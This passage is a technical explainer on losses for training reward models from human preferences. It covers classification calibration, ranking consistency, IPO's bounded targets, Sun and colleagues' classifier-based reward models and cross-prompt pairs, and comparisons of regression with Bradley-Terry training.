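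Once a pair is in the right order, the logistic, probit, exponential and Savage losses keep widening the gap, but push less as it grows. The hinge and squared hinge losses stop once the gap reaches 1. The squared loss shrinks the easy pair's gap from 3 towards 1, and in this example it pushes harder on that pair than on the close one. This makes little sense if the preferred response in the easy pair really is much better. A larger c reduces the problem. With c = 3, the easy pair's gap doesn't change, and the push on the mislabelled pair is only about twice the push on the close one.

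### Classification calibration

Developers who care only about order need assurance that minimising a substitute loss also minimises the number of misordered pairs. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) give the standard condition in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. A loss f is classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, requiring the gap to be zero or have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable average loss. They prove that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

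All the convex losses in the table pass this test, but a convex loss with a kink at zero fails it. One of their examples is a loss equal to exp(−2z) for negative z and exp(−z) for positive z. It is convex and always falls as z grows, but if 60% of annotators prefer one response, the best gap is exactly zero. The loss penalizes disagreement with the minority so heavily that scoring the two responses equally gives a lower average loss than ranking either one higher.

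Bartlett and colleagues also bound how much accuracy a model can lose through imperfect training. If its average hinge loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the model disagrees with new labels at most 1 percentage point more often than the best possible predictor. For the same gap in loss, the bound is 10 points with the squared hinge loss and about 14 with the exponential loss. By this measure, the hinge loss is the best substitute for accuracy, and it doesn't matter that it doesn't estimate probabilities.

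### When gaps have to add up

These results assume that the gap for each pair can be chosen independently. In a reward model, the gaps are differences between scores, so this assumption doesn't hold in general.

Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 64.7% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. For each pair on its own, the hinge loss is lowest when the preferred option scores 1 higher than the other. But if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C, and the loss is large for the 35.3% of annotators who chose C over A. The total loss is lowest when A and B get the same score, 1 above C, because annotators agree more about B and C than about A and B. This ignores the majority preference for A over B. The logistic loss recovers the correct scores from the same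 data.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for ranking. In their setting, each item is either good or bad with some probability, and the aim is to maximise the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one. This chance is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. A loss is consistent if driving its average towards the lowest value that any scoring function can achieve also drives the AUC towards its maximum. They show that the hinge loss is calibrated but inconsistent, and that a pairwise loss is consistent if it is

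- convex,
- differentiable everywhere,
- non-increasing, and
- negative in slope at zero.

The logistic, probit, exponential and squared hinge losses satisfy all four conditions. The hinge loss is not differentiable at 1. The plain squared loss increases beyond c, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

This setting is close to preference learning. Agarwal gives the probability that x is the good item in a pair with one good and one bad item, and the formula is exactly the Bradley-Terry one, with an item's odds of being good as its strength. Agarwal also reviews a result that if the average logistic or exponential loss on pairs is within ε of its minimum, the chance of misranking a pair is within √(2ε) of its own minimum. Reducing the excess loss from 0.02 to 0.005 halves this bound, from 20 percentage points to 10. Agarwal's main theorem gives similar bounds for losses computed on one item at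 a time.

### When the choices do not come from scores

The guarantees weaken when no set of scores could have produced the choices. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) studies feedback made up of pairwise preferences, each with a penalty for ranking the pair in the wrong order. The goal is the order with the lowest average total penalty. Finding that order is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no convex loss that can be minimised efficiently will always yield it.

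More surprisingly, convex losses also fail in cases that Duchi and colleagues call low-noise. In these cases, whenever i beats j and j beats k on balance, the net penalty in favour of i over k is at least the sum of the other two:

a(i,k) − a(k,i) ≥ a(i,j) − a(j,i) + a(j,k) − a(k,j).

Their theorem covers every training loss that adds up h(penalty) × f(score gap) over the arrows, where f is convex and bounded below, and h is continuous and increasing with h(0) = 0. For every such loss, some low-noise feedback leads to the wrong order. With three items and arrows only from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, let h(i,j) be the average weight that the loss gives to the arrow from i to j. If 1 beats 3 on balance, the loss fails whenever

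h(2,3) < h(3,1)·h(1,2) / (h(1,3) + h(1,2)),

or whenever the same inequality holds with h(1,2) and h(2,3) exchanged.

In one of their examples, 25% of all comparisons favour A over B, 1% favour B over C, 50% favour A over C and 24% favour C over A. The order with the fewest disagreements is A, B, C. A logistic fit to these shares gives scores of 0.79 for A, 0 for C and −2.47 for B. B ends up last, although it won every comparison with C, because it lost every comparison with A and was compared with C too rarely to offset those losses.

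The result is limited because it relies on preferences that no increasing link can explain. A always beats B and B always beats C, but A beats C only 68% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the logistic loss would recover the right order for any mixture of pairs that connects the responses. The risk identified by the theorem comes from messy preferences and uneven sampling, and it applies to the hinge, squared and exponential losses as well as the logistic.

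Duchi and colleagues propose a loss that is linear in the score gaps, plus a strictly convex penalty that grows faster than linearly and keeps the scores finite. If the net preferences contain no cycle, this loss finds the right order exactly when every item that beats another on balance also has larger total net wins. In the example, the totals are 0.51 for A, −0.24 for B and −0.27 for C, so the loss orders them correctly. The loss also outperformed conventional ranking losses in their experiment on recommending items from users' ratings. Their later paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013), proposes combining partial preferences before fitting the scores.

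### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

The best-known argument for the squared loss, from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), concerns the size of the scores, whereas calibration concerns their order. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. At an infinite gap, the trained language model gives the losing response a probability of zero however large τ is, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

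Unanimity is common in preference data because most pairs have only one label. Even if only 80% of annotators would prefer a response, its observed preference rate is 100% when the single label favors it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a family of training objectives:

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ × KL(trained model, starting model).

Here y is a response from the trained model, y′ is a response from the distribution that supplied the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The problem arises because the log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Setting Ψ(p) = p instead makes the reward a response's average win rate, which can't exceed 1.

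In a simple example, the starting model and the dataset's distribution each produce two responses with equal probability, and one response always beats the other. If a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, so the reward gap is 1/2. Training gives the winner a probability of 62% with τ = 1 and 51% with τ = 10, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

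Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains on single preference labels with a squared loss. If a response's score is τ log(π(y)/π0(y)), as in DPO, the loss is proportional to (z − 1/2)², where z is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The target gap is 1/2 for every pair, but the scores that minimise the expected loss equal the win rates up to an additive constant. This is because a response that usually wins is pushed up more often than down, and the average of these pushes reflects its win rate. The proof requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The scores also depend on that distribution, whereas Bradley-Terry scores do not if the model is correct.

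The experiments used small artificial problems without language models. In one, each pair of three possible actions was compared once, and the results were consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the top action at every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the starting distribution when τ was large.

### Other ways to bound the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping, like the squared loss, can limit the gap. They also acknowledge that separate reward models are usually regularised and never reach the infinite scores that would minimise the logistic loss. Their argument is therefore weaker for reward models than for DPO, which has no separate reward model to underfit.

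Early stopping limits the gap because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks quickly as the gap grows. When a single gap is a free parameter under plain gradient descent, widening it from 5 to 10 takes more than 140 times as long as widening it from 0 to 5. Optimisers such as Adam, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used, weaken this effect by enlarging the steps when gradients are small. A penalty on large gaps gives a firmer limit. For example, adding 0.005z² to the logistic loss stops the gap for a unanimous pair from growing beyond about 3.4.

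Developers can also soften the labels. If training treats each recorded choice as 95% certain, the loss becomes

−0.95 log σ(z) − 0.05 log σ(−z),

which is lowest at a gap of 2.94 when the labels are unanimous. The KL penalty then works again, since training multiplies the winner's odds by 19 with τ = 1 and by only 1.3 with τ = 10. The disadvantage is that softening also shrinks gaps that were already finite. If 77% of annotators prefer a response, the gap falls from 1.21 to 1.06. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers does not have the same effect, because unanimous labels still push the gap up without limit.

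A more selective approach softens each label by a different amount. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) trains a separate preference model and uses its estimated probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels. Zhang proves a tighter bound on the error on new data than for DPO with hard labels, because the estimated probabilities vary less than single choices. This seems to suit the 80% example better than a uniform 95%, provided the preference model's estimates are good.

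*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the squared loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both responses could become a hundred times less likely without changing the loss, even though the language model would have moved far from its starting point.

The bounded target can leave the less preferred response more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens at zero IPO loss whenever the starting model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log probability. With τ = 0.1, training to zero loss raises the log ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by exactly 5. If the starting model makes the rejected response about 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the log ratio rises from −8 to −3, and the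 rejected response is still 20 times as likely. The scores are nevertheless in the right order, because they measure the change from the starting model.

### Experiments that vary only the loss

Tang and colleagues compared six of these losses by training a language model directly with each, without a separate reward model. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO and the hinge loss gives the ranking part of a method called SLiC. The other three were the exponential, squared hinge and Savage losses. The task was summarisation, and the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model were treated as the ground truth. For each loss they tried a range of values of τ and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and tested the model every 2,000 steps.

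With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. The best win rates were similar and came at similar KL divergences. The exponential loss did slightly better, but the difference may have been chance. The best τ differed clearly between losses. It was around 1 for the squared and squared hinge losses and mostly around 10 for the rest, so a comparison at one fixed τ could have made almost any of these losses look best.

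Tang and colleagues explain part of this with an approximation for small gaps, where every smooth loss is close to a squared loss. The ratio of the loss's curvature to its slope at zero then determines how strongly it restrains the language model. This ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss with c = 1, so the logistic loss should need about twice the τ to restrain the model equally. The exponential loss also has a ratio of 1, but in the experiment it behaved more like the logistic loss, probably because it keeps widening larger gaps while the squared loss reduces them.

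In a second test, a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries against those of a fixed opponent. The best results for each loss, with τ between 0.1 and 1, were again about equal, and the choice of τ mattered more than the choice of loss. Zhang's more recent experiments also suggest that factors other than the shape of the loss matter. Zhang attributes much of the advantage of iterative DPO, which alternates between generating responses and training on them, to the separate preference model it adds.

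All of these comparisons concern direct training of language models. Tang and colleagues prove that exactly minimising each direct loss gives the same language model as reinforcement learning with the reward function that exactly minimises that loss, so with perfect training the comparisons' results would also hold for separate reward models. In practice, reward models stop short of the minimum, and how far short depends on the loss. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between a pair's rewards once it reaches the margin, while the logistic loss would keep widening it if training continued. A fair test on reward models would train the same network on the same pairs with each loss, compare best-of-N results, and then tune τ separately for each loss before comparing reinforcement learning results.

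## Ordinary classifiers that score one response at a time

A pairwise loss needs the scores of both responses in a pair, even when nobody reads it as a probability model of choice. Sun and colleagues propose dropping this requirement too. If a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, they argue, an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can learn the ranking from single responses. Their method has four steps:

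1. Split each preference pair into two separate examples, each with its own copy of the prompt.
2. Label the winner 1 and the loser 0.
3. Train any binary classifier on these examples, ignoring which responses met each other.
4. Use the classifier's logit as the reward. The logit is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to label 1.

In the South African example, the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers become separate training examples, with labels 1 and 0 respectively. The method differs from Bradley-Terry only in training, since a trained Bradley-Terry reward model also scores one response at a time. Even *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which predicts a distribution of ratings for each response, trains on pairs.

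With the usual logistic loss for classifiers, a pair contributes

loss = −log σ(s(winner)) − log σ(−s(loser)),

where s is the logit. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this one depends on more than the score gap. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3, it is 1.06, compared with 0.26 for Bradley-Terry, mostly because the losing answer has a positive score. Adding 100 to both scores would make it enormous. A classifier's scores therefore have a fixed zero, which belongs to a response with an even chance of winning.

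### From errors on single responses to errors on pairs

In a Bradley-Terry model, swapping the two responses always reverses the prediction. A classifier has no such constraint and may predict that both responses won. Sun and colleagues argue that a classifier with enough data will learn the constraint anyway, and they support this with a union bound. In terms of errors, the bound is

P(at least one error in a pair) ≤ P(error on the winner) + P(error on the loser).

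If the classifier misclassifies 10% of winners and 10% of losers, at least 80% of pairs contain no error. In each of those pairs the winner has a positive logit and the loser a negative one, so the scores rank the two responses as the annotator did.

Both versions of the paper instead state the bound in terms of agreement, saying that the probability that both predictions are correct is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is correct. This is true, but raising an upper bound on agreement doesn't guarantee more agreement, so the argument needs the version stated in terms of errors.

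Even that version is weak when labels are hard to predict from one response. A mediocre response wins about half its comparisons, so no classifier can predict its label reliably. But the classifier can still rank responses correctly, because a pair is in the right order whenever the winner has the higher logit, even if both logits are positive. What the logit measures gives a better reason to trust the method.

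### What the logit measures

Call the other response in a pair the opponent. A classifier that fits the data perfectly gives each response its probability of winning against the opponents it meets. If annotators follow a link F, a response with true reward r wins with probability

E[F(r − r′)],

where the average is over the opponents' rewards r′. If every response faces the same distribution of opponents, this probability rises with r for any strictly increasing F. The logit rises with the probability, so the classifier ranks all responses correctly whether the link is logistic, probit or something else.

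This probability is the response's Borda count, its average share of comparisons won. The classifier estimates it directly.

However, the logit does not preserve the sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose opponents are equally likely to have a reward of 0, 1 or 4, and annotators follow the logistic link. The table shows what a perfect classifier would learn.

| True reward | Chance of winning | Logit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
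|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.2% | 1.46 | 1.03 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 42.6% | −0.30 | −1.97 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 26.2% | −1.03 | −2.97 | −0.77 |

The true gaps of 3 and 1 become 1.76 and 0.74. Reducing τ could correct the overall shrinkage in reinforcement learning, but not the change in their ratio. The ranking is still perfect. The union bound is useless here because the best possible classifier gets about 29% of single labels wrong, so the bound allows errors in up to 58% of pairs.

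The lower bound in the table comes from Sun and colleagues, who relate the logit to the Bradley-Terry score through Jensen's inequality. Write p = exp(r) for the strength of a response and p′ for its opponent's. The response wins with probability p/(p + p′), which is a convex function of p′. The average over opponents is therefore at least p/(p + E[p′]), so the odds of winning are at least p/E[p′]. Taking logarithms gives

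logit ≥ r − log E[exp(r′)].

The last term is the same for every response if they all face the same opponents. Applying the same argument to the chance of losing gives the upper bound, r + log E[exp(−r′)].

These bounds keep the logit within a band around the true reward, but they can't establish the order of responses by themselves because the bands can overlap, as they do in the table for responses worth 0 and 1. The bounds also assume the logistic link, whereas the argument from increasing F does not. Both arguments require every response to be compared with the same kinds of opponents.

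### When opponents differ

Suppose a response with reward 2 is always compared with one with reward 3, and a response with reward 0 is always compared with one with reward −1. Under the logistic link, the response with reward 2 wins 27% of the time, so the classifier gives it a logit of −1. The response with reward 0 wins 73% of the time and gets a logit of +1. The classifier therefore ranks the worse response higher, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make this ranking more certain.

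Bradley-Terry training avoids this mistake if the features connect the two pairs. Suppose a single feature equals the true reward. In each pair, the two responses differ by 1 in that feature and the better one wins 73% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives the feature a weight of 1 and ranks all four responses correctly.

Whether the classifier puts the responses in the right order depends on how flexible it is. A linear classifier can't follow the win rates up and down as the feature increases. Its best weight is about 0.19, which shrinks the gaps to a fifth of their true size but keeps all four responses in order. A decision tree can fit each response's win rate, and it would get the order wrong because the win rates themselves are out of order.

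In ordinary preference data, this example would usually involve two prompts, with responses worth 3 and 2 to one and 0 and −1 to the other. The classifier ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. If a developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same language model, every response to a given prompt is compared against the same distribution of responses, so its win rate rises with its reward. That distribution differs between prompts, so the classifier measures how good a response is relative to other responses to the same prompt.

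This is harmless for best-of-N sampling, which never compares responses to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training on same-prompt pairs doesn't determine a common zero for different prompts either. But the classifier has another problem in reinforcement learning, because it shrinks gaps by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose the language model gives each of two responses to a prompt half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. A true gap of 1 becomes a gap of 0.94 between logits, while a true gap of 4 becomes 2.10. The logits can't differ by more than 2.20, however large the true gap, because the better response ties half its comparisons and so wins at most 75%.

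The classifier can also misrank responses to the same prompt if the two responses in each pair come from different sources. For example, a developer might always pair a strong language model, whose responses are typically worth 2, with a weak one, whose responses are typically worth 0. A response worth 1 would then win about 73% of the time if it came from the strong model, but only 27% if it came from the weak one. The classifier would learn to reward the strong model's style, even where that style adds nothing to quality. With the right features, Bradley-Terry training can account for the opponent's quality. The classifier is therefore risky for developers who pair responses of similar quality or mix responses from many models.

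### More than 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two objectives in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and with a version of each that they fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which each had about 42,000 training prompts. Every language model wrote ten responses to each training prompt.

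They did not train a whole language model as the reward model. They used Gemma 2B to turn each prompt and response into a list of features, or embedding, and kept these embeddings fixed. On top of them they trained one of three reward models:

- a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss,
- the same network as a classifier,
- gradient-boosted trees as a classifier, using the LightGBM library.

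An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and simulated annotators picked the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' true rewards. Six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. The number of labelled pairs ranged from 5,000 to 40,000, and the researchers repeated each set-up with five random seeds.

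In the evaluation, each reward model chose the best of 500 responses to each of roughly 2,300 test prompts, and the true reward of its choices was measured. Because the embeddings were fixed, each run took less than half an hour on one processor core.

The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry model on both datasets. Their lead depended on label quality, as the next table shows for 40,000 pairs.

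| β | Wrong labels, harmlessness | Wrong labels, helpfulness | Better objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifier, in general |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifier, in general |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifier, in general |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley-Terry |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley-Terry |

The switch happens somewhere between 14% and 28% wrong labels, but the study has no data in that range. Real annotators' error rates may well fall there, since OpenAI's labellers, judging by how often they agreed, chose the worse response at least 16% of the time on average. The study therefore doesn't show which objective would suit labels like theirs.

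With β = 1, the classifiers led at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs and improved more consistently as the data grew. But about 30% of the labels in that test were wrong, so it mainly shows that more data of the same poor quality didn't remove the classifiers' advantage. In the longer version of their paper, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts from two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and the classifiers again generally did better.

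### Why the classifiers might have led

A wrong link function can't explain these results, because the simulated annotators followed the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, apart from the factor β, which the network can absorb by rescaling its scores. Fixed embeddings may miss part of the true reward, which would make the choice probabilities deviate slightly from that curve. This effect should be smallest when β is small and random choice dominates, which is where the classifiers did best.

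Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier has an easier target. The probability that one response beats another depends on both of them, while the classifier's target averages over opponents and so varies less:

variance of P(y beats y′) = variance of P(y wins) + average variance due to the opponent.

The equation is correct, but a target that varies less is not necessarily easier to learn. The labels are just as random as before, and the classifier has less information for predicting them, because averaging over opponents turns their quality into noise. When opponents are equally likely to have a reward of 0, 1 or 4, the true rewards of both responses explain 44% of the variance in the labels, while the reward of one response alone explains 21%.

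Statistical theory would also favour Bradley-Terry here, at least with plenty of data. If a model with a fixed number of parameters is correct, no other standard estimation method is more precise than maximum likelihood in large samples. The classifiers' lead therefore probably comes from how the networks trained on limited, noisy data.

The classifier's loss may regularise the scores. It penalises any losing response with a high score, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Regularisation usually helps when labels are noisy, because it stops a network from fitting the incorrect labels, and reduces accuracy when labels are clean. That would fit the pattern in the table. If this explanation is right, a stronger penalty on large scores or earlier stopping should give the Bradley-Terry network the same benefit.

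The study didn't test this, since the researchers used the same learning rate, network size and stopping rule throughout to keep the comparison simple. They acknowledge that tuning each set-up would very likely improve the results. Identical settings may not treat the methods equally, because splitting the pairs doubles the number of training examples, so a classifier may take twice as many steps in each pass through the data. Shared settings can make this comparison misleading, as they could in Tang and colleagues' comparison of pairwise losses.

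The results for boosted trees also change both the model and the objective. Sun and colleagues trained trees only as classifiers and considered a neural network the only practical choice for Bradley-Terry. In principle, boosted trees can minimise a pairwise loss as well, because fitting each new tree requires only the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. The fair test of the objective is therefore to compare the neural network trained as a classifier with the one trained on Bradley-Terry.

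### What fixed embeddings and simulated labels leave out

The choice of pairs also favored the classifier. The main tests drew both responses at random from the same language model for the same prompt. Under these conditions, the win rate preserves the order of responses within a prompt. Pairs from models of unequal strength would have been a harder test.

Developers normally train the whole language model, so that its features adapt to the objective. The effect on the comparison is hard to predict. A classifier has to separate the quality of a response from the typical quality of responses to its prompt, and a large network might learn to do this better than a small one with fixed features. It might also memorise noisy labels or learn the style of a strong model more easily.

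The simulated annotators made independent mistakes, mostly on close pairs, and agreed on a single underlying reward. Real annotators can prefer confident false answers or disagree about what they want. Neither objective would correct these problems, and a study with simulated labels can't show which objective they affect more.

Best-of-500 sampling doesn't test the sizes of the gaps between scores, so the study provides no evidence about how well the classifier's logits would work in reinforcement learning.

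### Comparing responses to different prompts

The classifier never uses the pairing, so the two responses don't have to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to randomly chosen prompts. Each response is then compared with responses from the whole dataset, so the classifier's logit becomes the same increasing function of the true reward for every prompt. The response with reward 2 would no longer lose most of its comparisons just because its prompt attracts good answers. For Bradley-Terry, such comparisons determine a common zero across prompts.

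They argue that the practice reduces labelling errors. Suppose responses to one prompt are worth 0 and 1, and responses to another are worth 3 and 4. Under the logistic link, annotators label same-prompt pairs correctly 73% of the time. For pairs that mix the prompts, they are correct 94% of the time, because the gaps are between 2 and 4 instead of 1.

Sun and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, that this distribution has the same shape for all prompts, and that annotators' accuracy is an increasing, concave function of the reward gap. Under these assumptions, annotators' expected accuracy is at least as high on random cross-prompt pairs as on same-prompt pairs. In the proof, a difference between the prompts' average rewards moves the gaps away from zero, where annotators are least accurate. When some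 prompts' rewards vary more than others', the spread of the cross-prompt gaps is also at least the average of the spreads of the two prompts' same-prompt gaps.

But more accurate labels aren't always more informative. In the example, most cross-prompt labels show only that the second prompt has better responses. To tell the responses worth 0 and 1 apart, a developer would have to notice that one wins 3% of its cross-prompt comparisons and the other 8%, whereas their win rates against each other are 27% and 73%. Based on the error bound for rewards in the same paper's convergence theorem, the researchers even recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, which makes the labels less accurate.

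The two recommendations are compatible when responses share features. Under the logistic link, one comparison provides information about a pair's score gap in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first response wins. This quantity is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so close pairs are better for estimating separate scores. But if the score is a weight times a feature, the information about the weight is proportional to P(1 − P) times the squared feature difference. With a true weight of 1, that is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.41 at a gap of 3, with a maximum at a gap of about 2.4. When most same-prompt pairs have gaps well below this, wider pairs can provide more information about which features matter.

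In experiments with 40,000 pairs and β = 1, cross-prompt comparisons led to better choices than same-prompt comparisons for both datasets and all three reward models. Sun and colleagues then varied the reward gaps by ranking the ten responses to each prompt by their true reward. When they paired the two middle responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs had a smaller advantage but did no obvious harm.

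Cross-prompt pairs helped most in the set-ups where same-prompt gaps were smallest. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt had gaps almost as small as those of the two middle responses, which suggests that ordinary preference data often lack variety. Cross-prompt pairs also helped the Bradley-Terry model, although only the classifier needs opponents to be treated equally. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from wider gaps than from equal treatment of opponents.

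The simulation avoids the main practical difficulty of comparing responses to different prompts. A simulated annotator can compare a poem with an answer about taxes by subtracting one score from the other, but a person would first have to decide what it means for one to be better, and might simply choose the response to the more interesting prompt. The simulated scores are also questionable. If the reward model used as the annotator was trained only on same-prompt pairs, its training data did not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

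### Training on ratings

Developers can also ask annotators to rate each response on its own, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They then train the reward model by regression, minimising the squared error between its prediction and the rating. Unlike the classifier's label, the rating doesn't depend on whether the response faced a strong or weak opponent, so the response worth 2 would get a higher rating than the response worth 0 if annotators used the scale consistently.

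Comparing ratings with preferences fairly requires both kinds of label for the same responses, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair, rating both responses and stating which was better and by how much. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference on average, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Preferences still added detail, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same rating.

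Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
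| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The margin version subtracts m, the stated strength of preference (1, 2 or 3), from the score gap inside the logistic function. The scaled version instead multiplies the loss by m, which has the same effect as repeating the pair m times and doesn't require the score gap to exceed any particular size.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley-Terry do about equally well when each uses all the information in its labels. Their figures support this, because the difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is too small to favor either method when 2,985 test pairs give each accuracy a sampling error of roughly half a percentage point. Regression's lead over ordinary Bradley-Terry is larger, but ordinary Bradley-Terry discards the strength of preference, while the ratings used for regression retain some of it.

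Regression and Bradley-Terry models differ more in their scores than in their accuracies. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model gave scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and they warn that such a score can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

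In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, however, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found that regression did much better than Bradley-Terry with smaller language models. They trained 40 models with between 0.5 and 10 billion parameters on the same two sets of labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average RewardBench score was 83.2% with regression and 68.7% with Bradley-Terry.

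They add that the gap was much smaller for stronger models, naming Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but their detailed results don't clearly support this. The gaps for those two models were 10.4 and 15.8 percentage points, compared with only 2.8 for the much weaker Gemma 2B. For Phi-3-small, Bradley-Terry was ahead by 1.7 points.

Differences in training may explain much of regression's lead. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass through the preference pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates, the first 20 at a reduced learning rate. The regression models made two passes through the separately rated responses, so they had at least four times as many updates if their batches also contained 64 responses. Several Bradley-Terry models scored below 60%, not far above guessing, which suggests they hadn't finished learning. The regression models also benefited from preference labels, because Ahrabian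 and colleagues searched for the weights on the five rated qualities that best predicted preferences in the validation data.

The two comparisons therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence about what each kind of label can achieve, although it concerns only one large model. Ahrabian and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training can do badly with smaller models and a short training run, but they don't establish that the loss is responsible.

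Combining both kinds of label may be more useful than choosing one. Wang and colleagues got their best results by training on ratings first and then on preferences. Extrapolating the change between the two stages raised the accuracy from 93.7% to 94.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained both objectives at once on a shared network with separate outputs for the preference score and the ratings.

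Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts unlike those in the training data. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse in best-of-N sampling than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because the weak regression model lowered the quality of the combined score. Joint training did better than either approach, even when they used only the preference output to choose responses. Training on the ratings had apparently improved the shared features, which improved the Bradley-Terry score without any change to its link function.
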